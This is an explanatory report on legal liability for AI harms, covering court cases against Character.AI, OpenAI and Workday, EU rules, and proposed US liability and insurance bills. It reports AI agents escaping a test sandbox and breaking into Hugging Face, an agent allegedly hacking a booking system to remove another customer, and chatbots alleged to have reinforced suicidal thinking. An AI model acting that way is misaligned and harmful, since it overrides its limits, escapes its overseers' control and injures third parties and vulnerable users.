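If the methotrexate patient lived in Liverpool, she would therefore probably have to prove that one of the companies had been careless. A contract claim would be difficult because she paid nothing for the app and had no dealings with the model's developer. English courts already make the parties in larger lawsuits disclose documents that hurt their own case, so she might get much the same evidence as the patient in Munich. But she could not rely on the EU's presumptions for complex products. If the evidence showed that both companies had tested the app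 thoroughly and neither had expected the error, she would probably lose.

The taskforce's conclusion that existing law is sufficient is consistent with this result. It examined whether courts have the legal principles to decide who is responsible, and they do. Sometimes courts will find that nobody is responsible, and Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the victim then bears the loss. The EU decided that the manufacturer should bear it instead, because the manufacturer knows more about the product and can spread the cost over all its customers.

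One part of the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland, must adopt the EU's new directive by the same December deadline as EU members, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Once it does, a patient in Belfast could win compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether product liability there should cover software too.

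## Lawsuits against AI companies in American courts

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's new rules, so people harmed by AI there mostly sue under older laws on negligence, defective products and discrimination. In an ordinary injury case, the victim has to prove that the company owed them a duty, that it breached that duty or its product was defective, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

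| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | What a court has decided | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies, federal court in Florida | A chatbot exploited a 14-year-old and reinforced his suicidal thoughts | Most claims could proceed | Settled and dismissed in October 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI, state court in California | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old to kill himself | One judge should handle it with similar cases | Pending, possibly for years |
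| Mobley v. Workday, federal court in California | Hiring software screens out applicants who are older, Black or disabled | The software's vendor can be sued, and older applicants can sue together | No finding yet on whether the software discriminates |
| California v. OpenAI, state court in California | OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Nothing yet | Filed on November 16, 2026 |

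None of the four cases has reached a verdict. The courts have so far ruled on whether and how the cases can continue, not on whether the allegations are true.

### Who owes a duty to whom

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk with AI-generated characters. Garcia alleged that one of these characters drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

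In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway accepted that the company could owe its users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

She also kept Google in the case. The order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, cites Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" in Character.AI's language model, including access to Google's cloud computing. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app. The ruling is encouraging for someone like the hospital patient at the start of this report, because it suggests that a company further up the supply chain can be a defendant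 if it contributed enough to the product.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them. Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, those employers had given its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. On that reasoning, a company that sells an employer an ordinary spreadsheet would not be liable for how the employer uses it to sort applicants.

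The ruling fills a gap in New York City's hiring law, which puts no duties on vendors. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

Duties to strangers are harder to establish. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Courthouse News reports that the executor of her estate claims OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, are liable for what Soelberg did. Since 1976, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. That duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI would surely deny having such a relationship with each of its users.

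Soelberg's own estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that case or pause it while the state case went ahead, but the judge refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

### Defective design or protected speech

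A plaintiff suing under product liability has to show that the chatbot is a product. According to Mealey's *Judge* (2025), Conway ruled that Character.AI could be one under Florida law, but she made a distinction similar to the one in the EU's recitals. Garcia could sue over defects in the app, such as inadequate age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply when the alleged defect is that the app generates harmful conversations.

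Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that OpenAI already had a safer design, because it could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). This argument is strong because a jury can compare two features of the same product without understanding how the model works. OpenAI could answer that cutting off a suicidal person is also risky, because a chatbot that stops replying cannot refer them to a crisis line.

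The law professor Ryan Calo expects American courts to hold AI companies to a negligence standard. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he calls strict liability unlikely under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Under a negligence standard, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but the industry has not agreed on what counts as careful practice. The audit standards that California wants to identify could help define it.

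Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole lawsuit. American courts have often rejected claims that a song, film or game led someone to harm themselves. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," according to Futurism. (An LLM is a large language model.) She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The defendants could have raised the free-speech defense again later in the case. Her ruling was therefore narrower than some headlines, which said that chatbots have no free-speech rights.

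The older cases are a poor fit because a song is the same for everyone who hears it, while a chatbot responds to one person and can keep going after that person mentions suicide. They are more relevant when a user asks for a sad story and gets one.

FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes Conway's analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review the ruling, and other judges need not follow it. The law professor Eric Goldman warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs "false hope" (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

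Online platforms have another defense in Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. Facebook, for example, is usually not liable for a user's post. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside this protection because a chatbot composes its own replies. An AI company could still argue that its model only rearranges material from users and websites. That argument would be most convincing if the chatbot had repeated a web page almost word for word.

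### Proving that the AI caused the harm

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it must be more than a remote or trivial one. It normally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

OpenAI's defense in the Raine case mostly disputes causation. In a November 2025 court filing, the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history showed that it was "not caused by ChatGPT." According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it.

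Both facts would matter to a jury, but neither settles the question. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, but they also make the danger easier to foresee if he told the chatbot about them. The 100 referrals show that one safeguard worked, but a jury would want to know what else the chatbot wrote in the same conversations. His parents would have to persuade the jury that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, though no record can show what he would have done.

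The user's own act makes this even harder. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions for people in the care of a hospital or prison and for people the defendant had driven to an uncontrollable impulse. Lawyers for the families can argue that a chatbot available all night to a distressed teenager comes close to the second exception. A jury could also find both sides at fault and reduce the damages. If it valued a claim at $5 million and put 40% of the fault on the user, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

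In Soelberg's case, two human decisions came between his use of the chatbot and the deaths. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusions. Even if a jury believes that, it must still decide whether he would have become violent without the chatbot.

Under the legal theory called disparate impact, Mobley has to identify a hiring practice and show that it rejects a protected group at a disproportionate rate, which he can do with statistics. He doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to discriminate, or explain how the software scored him. Workday could then defend the practice. In the age claims, for instance, it could show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

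In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in rejecting about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. A group that large can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see. However, thousands of employers configured the software in their own ways, and Workday argues that they did not follow one common practice. If Workday proves that, the court could split up the group, and most members would be unlikely to sue alone.

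### Inferring fault from the accident

Plaintiffs sometimes don't need to look inside the model at all. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the underlying data. Lawyers call a related rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." In California, it generally applies if:

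- the accident is of a kind that does not usually happen unless someone was careless;
- the defendant controlled whatever caused it;
- the victim's own voluntary acts did not contribute.

The red-light accident meets all three conditions, as long as nobody in the car was steering. Lior's view is persuasive for accidents like this because people already know what a careful driver does. It would help less in the Raine case, because Adam's own messages shaped the conversation and suicides happen even when no company has been careless. It would not help Mobley either, since most job applications fail for ordinary reasons.

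### Evidence and arbitration clauses

When inference isn't enough, plaintiffs need the company's records. They can demand test results, internal emails and safety logs through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But a defendant usually resists discovery until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, and until then plaintiffs have to build a case from what they can find. The Adams complaint, for example, relied on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media.

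Conway's ruling mattered because it gave Garcia a better chance of getting the companies' documents, even though it decided no facts. Because the case settled, the public will not see most of those documents at a trial. The terms of the settlement are confidential.

Some users cannot take their case to court because many AI companies' terms of service require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case without a jury, usually confidentially. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration and had relied on terms that limited its liability to $100. The company denied offering her $100.

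These clauses do not bind everyone. Minors can often cancel contracts they sign, and in California relatives who sue for a wrongful death are generally not bound by the dead person's agreement. Adams's estate can also point out that someone else had the conversations. An adult who signed up and survived is in the weakest position to challenge the clauses.

Raine's parents now have to wait along with many other families. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by late July and that lawyers expected at least 50. Coordination lets families share the cost of experts and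 discovery, but it makes each family's progress depend on a much larger case.

Courts can move faster when a plaintiff asks for protection rather than money. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

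### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and later let METR investigate the agents' behavior. The break-in is largely undisputed, so the lawsuit will mostly be about whether OpenAI broke the law.

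California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that it did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." Bonta makes several allegations about what OpenAI knew and did:

- It knew that its models were skilled at cyberattacks and sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively.
- It removed their usual protections during experiments.
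- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the break-in, that agents had already escaped.
- It learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The third allegation is probably the most damaging, because a company that has seen a warning can hardly claim that the accident was a surprise. The second is weaker by itself, because evaluators have good reasons to test a model without its filters, as the AVERI audit design recommends. Its strength depends mainly on whether OpenAI contained and monitored the models well enough.

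OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the detailed reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Its first argument could backfire, because if every lab already knew that agents might behave this way, OpenAI should have known too.

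The state has an easier task than Garcia or the Raines because it isn't seeking compensation. Under California's unfair competition law, it can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proving that anyone lost money. It mainly has to show that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. Hugging Face would have to bring its own lawsuit to recover its losses.

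The other claim, public nuisance, is less certain. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. States have tried to extend the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. California courts accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case. Bonta has to persuade a judge that one company's tests endanger everyone who depends on networked computers.

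Even a state can struggle to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were also demanding answers. An injured person has no subpoena power before suing and would probably get less evidence than a state.

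At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. One of them, Florida, also asks the court to hold Altman personally liable (Florida Attorney General).

### AB 316 and the autonomy defense

In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. California had already barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges. That law, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026.

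Air Canada made a similar argument after its customer service chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline said the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable, as MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts. An American judge would probably have rejected the argument even without AB 316, but the law saves plaintiffs from having to rebut it.

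If the patient who took methotrexate every day lived in Los Angeles, the app's maker could not defend itself by arguing that the model had invented the dose on its own. But AB 316 expressly allows it to present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the error, that another drug caused her illness, or that she or the model's developer was partly at fault. She would still have to prove every part of her claim.

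The boundary between the banned defense and the permitted ones is unclear. Defendants cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but they may be able to argue that they could not have predicted what it would do, and a skilled lawyer can often recast the first argument as the second. Courts will have to decide how much of this to accept. They may also have to decide whether AB 316 helps Bonta, since it refers to harm suffered by the plaintiff, and the plaintiff in his case is the state.

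AB 316 also covers ordinary users. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If that happened in California and the customer sued, the man could not defend himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. He could still argue that hacking was foreseeable to the agent's developer but not to him.

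### When Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Besides facing lawsuits, the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

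A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. Anyone with a claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy court and wait. Lenders with collateral generally get paid from that collateral first, and the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, are paid before ordinary claims. Victims usually share whatever remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, unless the company's insurance covers the victims' claims. For example, if $10 million remained for $100 million of these unsecured claims, a family with a $5 million judgment would receive $500,000.

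Character Technologies owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney offered $20 million for a license to the company's technology, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made an opening bid of $10 million in cash for other assets. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval.

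According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. If the court agrees, people harmed before the sale will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than sue the new owner, even though the platform keeps running. People harmed by the platform after the sale could sue the new owner.

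Garcia's case ended in the same month as the filing, but she and the companies had already told the court in January that they had agreed to settle. Families who sued later are worse off, though they may still be able to pursue other defendants, because a company's bankruptcy doesn't normally protect its business partners or founders. Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case is therefore more valuable than it looked in 2025, although other families would have to show that Google was involved in theirs.

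The states had been negotiating safety terms with Character Technologies but did not reach agreement before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. The states then asked that any buyer check users' ages properly, remove characters posing as doctors or therapists, and let users delete their data. The company had already ended open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states warned that a buyer could reverse this voluntary change.

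Children's conversations were among the disputed assets. The company says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. The states argue that it probably classified many minors as adults, because it did not check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025. Jones adds that deleting the chats would not remove what the models had learned from them. He wants the judge to consider an order like those the Federal Trade Commission has used to make other companies destroy models built with improperly collected data. Such an order would protect the children's privacy, but it could also reduce the value of the company's assets, leaving less money for its victims.

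## Bills to make AI developers pay for harm

The Trump administration hopes that lawsuits under existing law will keep AI companies careful without new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Existing law may not make AI developers pay for harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push opens blame game for models gone rogue*, adds that there are few precedents for how careful a developer must be, or for how to divide liability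 between the company that built a model and the one that used it.

Several bills would settle those questions in law. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published two model bills, which are templates for state legislators. Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. The SAFE AI Act, best known for its proposal to put government evaluators inside AI companies, also includes a liability rule. Congress has passed none of the federal bills.

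| Proposal | Basis of liability | Who pays | Which harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, and property damage |
| ARCH Act (institute's first bill) | A frontier model caused the harm | The largest developers | Catastrophes only |
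| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (institute's second bill) | A defect in the model | Developers, distributors and deployers | Whatever the state's product liability law covers |
| CLAIM Act | A developer's agent caused the harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Developers | Harm by AI agents |
| SAFE AI Act | A model took an action that nobody intended | Developers | Harm to third parties |
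| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Developers and operators | Hacking |

### The AI LEAD Act

Under the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a victim could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a false promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, so the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care."

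The victim would still have to show what was wrong with the product. In a case about a product's design, that usually means proving that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, much as Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT could have blocked conversations about self-harm. The victim would not have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect.

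The bill covers financial loss, which the EU's new directive leaves out. A court would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18, and the four-year deadline for suing would not start until the child became an adult. But the clause on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies, so Hugging Face probably could not have sued under it after the July break-in.

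A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the AI system or deliberately misused it. It would also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach. Suppose a defect in the record-summarizing software injured the hospital patient, and the vendor, which would count as a developer because it designed the software, then went bankrupt. The hospital could owe everything the vendor would have owed. That protects the patient and gives hospitals a reason to buy from vendors that can pay. But it also hurts startups, since a cautious hospital would avoid a vendor with little money. The rule would not have helped the families owed money by the bankrupt Character.AI, because the company was both developer and deployer.

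The objection about small firms is strongest against this bill, because it has no size threshold and defines AI broadly enough to include much ordinary statistical software. A student who published a free model could face the same claims as OpenAI, whereas the EU exempts free software that people develop outside a business. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, answers that the bill does not prescribe how companies must build their systems. That leaves them free to experiment, but a small company may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it wins. The summary lists one AI company, Bria AI, among the bill's supporters, along with the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and whose members would gain business.

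### Harm by AI agents

The bills from the fall of 2026 address a narrower problem, harm to people who never chose to use the AI. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

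Hugging Face is a clear example of such a third party. It had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to break in. Other cases will be harder to classify. For example, the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked its way into a fitness class wanted it to book the class but may not have intended it to hack anything. A developer would have an incentive to argue that he intended both.

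A different bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, is closer to negligence because it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. But it would also add criminal penalties and cover those who operate the agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's wish for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

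### Strict liability for dangerous activities

The ARCH Act (AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act) relies on the much older idea that someone can be liable for harm without having been careless. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner had to pay after his new reservoir flooded his neighbor's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. They generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

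The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares developing frontier AI to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. It argues that safeguards cannot remove the danger, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

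Courts have been reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical maker strictly liable after a toxic liquid leaked from a rail car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. AI developers could make the same argument about a disaster that better testing would have prevented. Its success would depend on how much of the risk would remain after careful testing, which nobody has measured. The ARCH Act would spare victims this dispute by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

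### What counts as a catastrophe

Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, strict liability would apply if a frontier model caused any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

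Deaths, injuries and damage count if they reach the threshold within 12 months, even if they come from many separate events. So the 200 hospital deaths in the earlier example would count together if one developer's models had caused them, which they would not under the Illinois law.

The deaths would not need a common cause either, so a developer could reach the threshold with 60 fatal dosing errors and 40 suicides. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the Act might therefore become an ordinary liability law for its most popular products, although the institute presents it as a law about disasters.

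The threshold also makes each victim's case harder to prove. A widow whose husband was the 30th person to die would have to show that the same developer's models killed at least 99 others within a year. If the total were only 99, she would have to prove negligence or a defect instead. She would have six years from the discovery of the injury to sue, which allows time for other cases to emerge. The state attorney general could also sue and would be better placed to find those cases.

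The plaintiff would also have to prove causation. If terrorists used both a chatbot and stolen laboratory notes to make a weapon, the developer would argue that the notes alone were enough. The developer would have the records of what the chatbot told the terrorists. The ARCH Act does not require developers to keep such records, but the institute's other bill does.

### Who pays within the chain of developers

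Only a "frontier AI developer" can be liable under the ARCH Act. To qualify, a company must have passed the computing threshold in California's SB 53 and must develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The definition excludes passive investors but includes a parent company that manages the work day to day, which makes it harder to avoid liability by putting the risky work in a subsidiary with no money.

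If several such companies helped create the model, the victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second trains it further to operate industrial equipment, and the model causes a $2 billion disaster. A court finds the first company 30% responsible and the second 70%, but the second has only $300 million. The victims can collect all $2 billion from the first, which can then recover at most $300 million of the $1.4 billion the second owes it. The first company ends up paying at least $1.7 billion, although its 30% share was $600 million.

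That outcome is harsh, but otherwise the victims would bear the missing $1.1 billion. It also gives the first company a reason to check who is modifying its model and whether they are insured. The company can do this while the model stays on its own servers, but it loses most of that control once it publishes the weights.

### Released model weights

A developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release, including harm from models that other people derive from those weights. If the developer published weights in 2028 and a criminal removed the safeguards and used the model to shut down a water system in 2031, the developer could owe the full cost.

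The foreseeability requirement makes this rule milder in one respect than the rule for models that stay private. It would rarely help the developer in the water-system case, because people routinely remove safeguards from open models. The bill also leaves unclear what happens after five years. A court could read the five years as a limit, or it could apply the general rule, which makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, with no time limit.

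Critics of liability for open models argue that the developer cannot monitor, update or withdraw copies it has given away. Supporters can reply that this is why the developer should take great care in deciding whether to release a model. Before release, it can test a version with the safeguards removed, or wait until defenses improve.

The critics argue more convincingly that liability could lead developers to withhold models that would do more good than harm. Researchers and small companies gain from free models, but the developer collects little of that value and would have to pay for all of the harm. The ARCH Act limits this problem by covering only catastrophes and the largest developers. Lawmakers could reduce it further by capping liability for releases that pass an independent assessment, although victims would then bear part of the loss.

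Another weakness of these bills is that they would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Many open models come from Chinese companies, and an American family would struggle to collect a judgment from a company with no assets in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a U.S. agent to receive legal papers. That would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but it wouldn't give the court any assets to seize.

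### Deployers and contracts

The ARCH Act would exempt everyone outside the chain of frontier developers, including deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. It would also cancel any contract term that makes an exempt party reimburse a frontier developer for its liability. A developer could not, for instance, sell its model to the hospital vendor on condition that the vendor pay any judgment against the developer.

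The ban exists because large developers can dictate terms to small customers that cannot inspect or repair the model. One objection is that it lets careless deployers escape liability. If some of the hospitals ignored their doctors' complaints about missing allergies and patients died as a result, those hospitals would owe nothing under the Act.

The institute answers that other laws still apply, so the families could sue those hospitals for negligence. In practice, most would sue the developer, because it is richer and they would not have to prove it was at fault. The developer might then try to recover part of the money, but the Act expressly gives it that right only against other frontier developers. It could protect itself beforehand by requiring an allergy check in its contracts and cutting off customers that skip it. That works for known dangers, but a developer with a million business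 customers cannot monitor each one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* handles deployers better. It applies the state's product liability law to frontier models, and deployers and distributors share liability for a defective model if their own conduct helped cause the harm. The victim has to prove a defect, but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Courts would consider, among other things, whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time and whether the developer had tested it independently. The developer must keep its test results and logs for at least six years. If it cannot produce them, the court may assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

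That bill also limits the defense that somebody else changed the model. The developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change, and that the change was substantial and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify.

Both of the institute's bills, like the AI LEAD Act, would cancel contract terms that force victims into private arbitration or restrict their right to sue. Courts are more likely to uphold this provision in the federal bill, because the Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration clauses. An AI company could probably still enforce its arbitration clause against a user who sued under a state version.

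### Why a company may skip a worthwhile safeguard

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. This would reduce the expected harm from $500 million a year (1% of $50 billion) to $100 million, so society would gain $400 million a year from a $100 million safeguard.

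A developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster would save that $400 million and buy the safeguard. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If this one could lose only $10 billion, the safeguard would cut its expected payments from $100 million to $20 million. That $80 million saving is less than the safeguard's $100 million price, so the company would not buy it. Under strict liability, buying the safeguard makes financial sense only for a company that could lose more than $12.5 billion.

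Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could survive a $50 billion judgment that would bankrupt a startup.

Strict liability does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Under negligence, a company that buys every reasonable safeguard owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway, so the safeguard removes its whole expected payment, rather than the four-fifths it would remove under strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* helps explain this difference. The table assumes that courts always recognize when a reasonable safeguard is missing.

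| Most the company can lose | Yearly saving from the safeguard under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $400 million | $500 million |
| $11 billion | $88 million | $110 million |
| $8 billion | $64 million | $80 million |

The company with $11 billion would buy the $100 million safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability. If victims could prove what was missing only half the time, however, the saving under negligence would drop to $55 million, and strict liability would again give the company more reason to be careful. This seems closer to reality, given how much of the evidence AI developers control. Unlike negligence, strict liability also compensates victims when a disaster happens despite every reasonable safeguard.

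Neither rule persuades the company with $8 billion, and a disaster that destroyed the company would leave most victims unpaid. The institute's model bills and the AI LEAD Act don't require developers to carry insurance or prove that they could pay damages.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model, as drivers must before driving. Suppose the law required a $15 billion policy and the insurer charged exactly its expected payout. The premium would be $150 million a year without the safeguard and $30 million with it. Even a company with almost no money of its own would buy the safeguard to save $120 million a year.

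This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and works. Otherwise it charges everyone the same premium, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. An audit could give the insurer that information. The insurer would also care whether the auditor was competent, because it would lose money if the auditor missed something.

The main obstacle is that insurers have become less willing to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from certain policies. One of Berkley's proposed exclusions covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard liability forms that many American insurers use, added optional exclusions for generative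 AI, effective January 2026.

These exclusions mostly apply to ordinary business policies, so they affect deployers as much as developers. A hospital's insurer might no longer pay when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice. If the developer is also exempt or bankrupt, the patient may have nobody to collect damages from.

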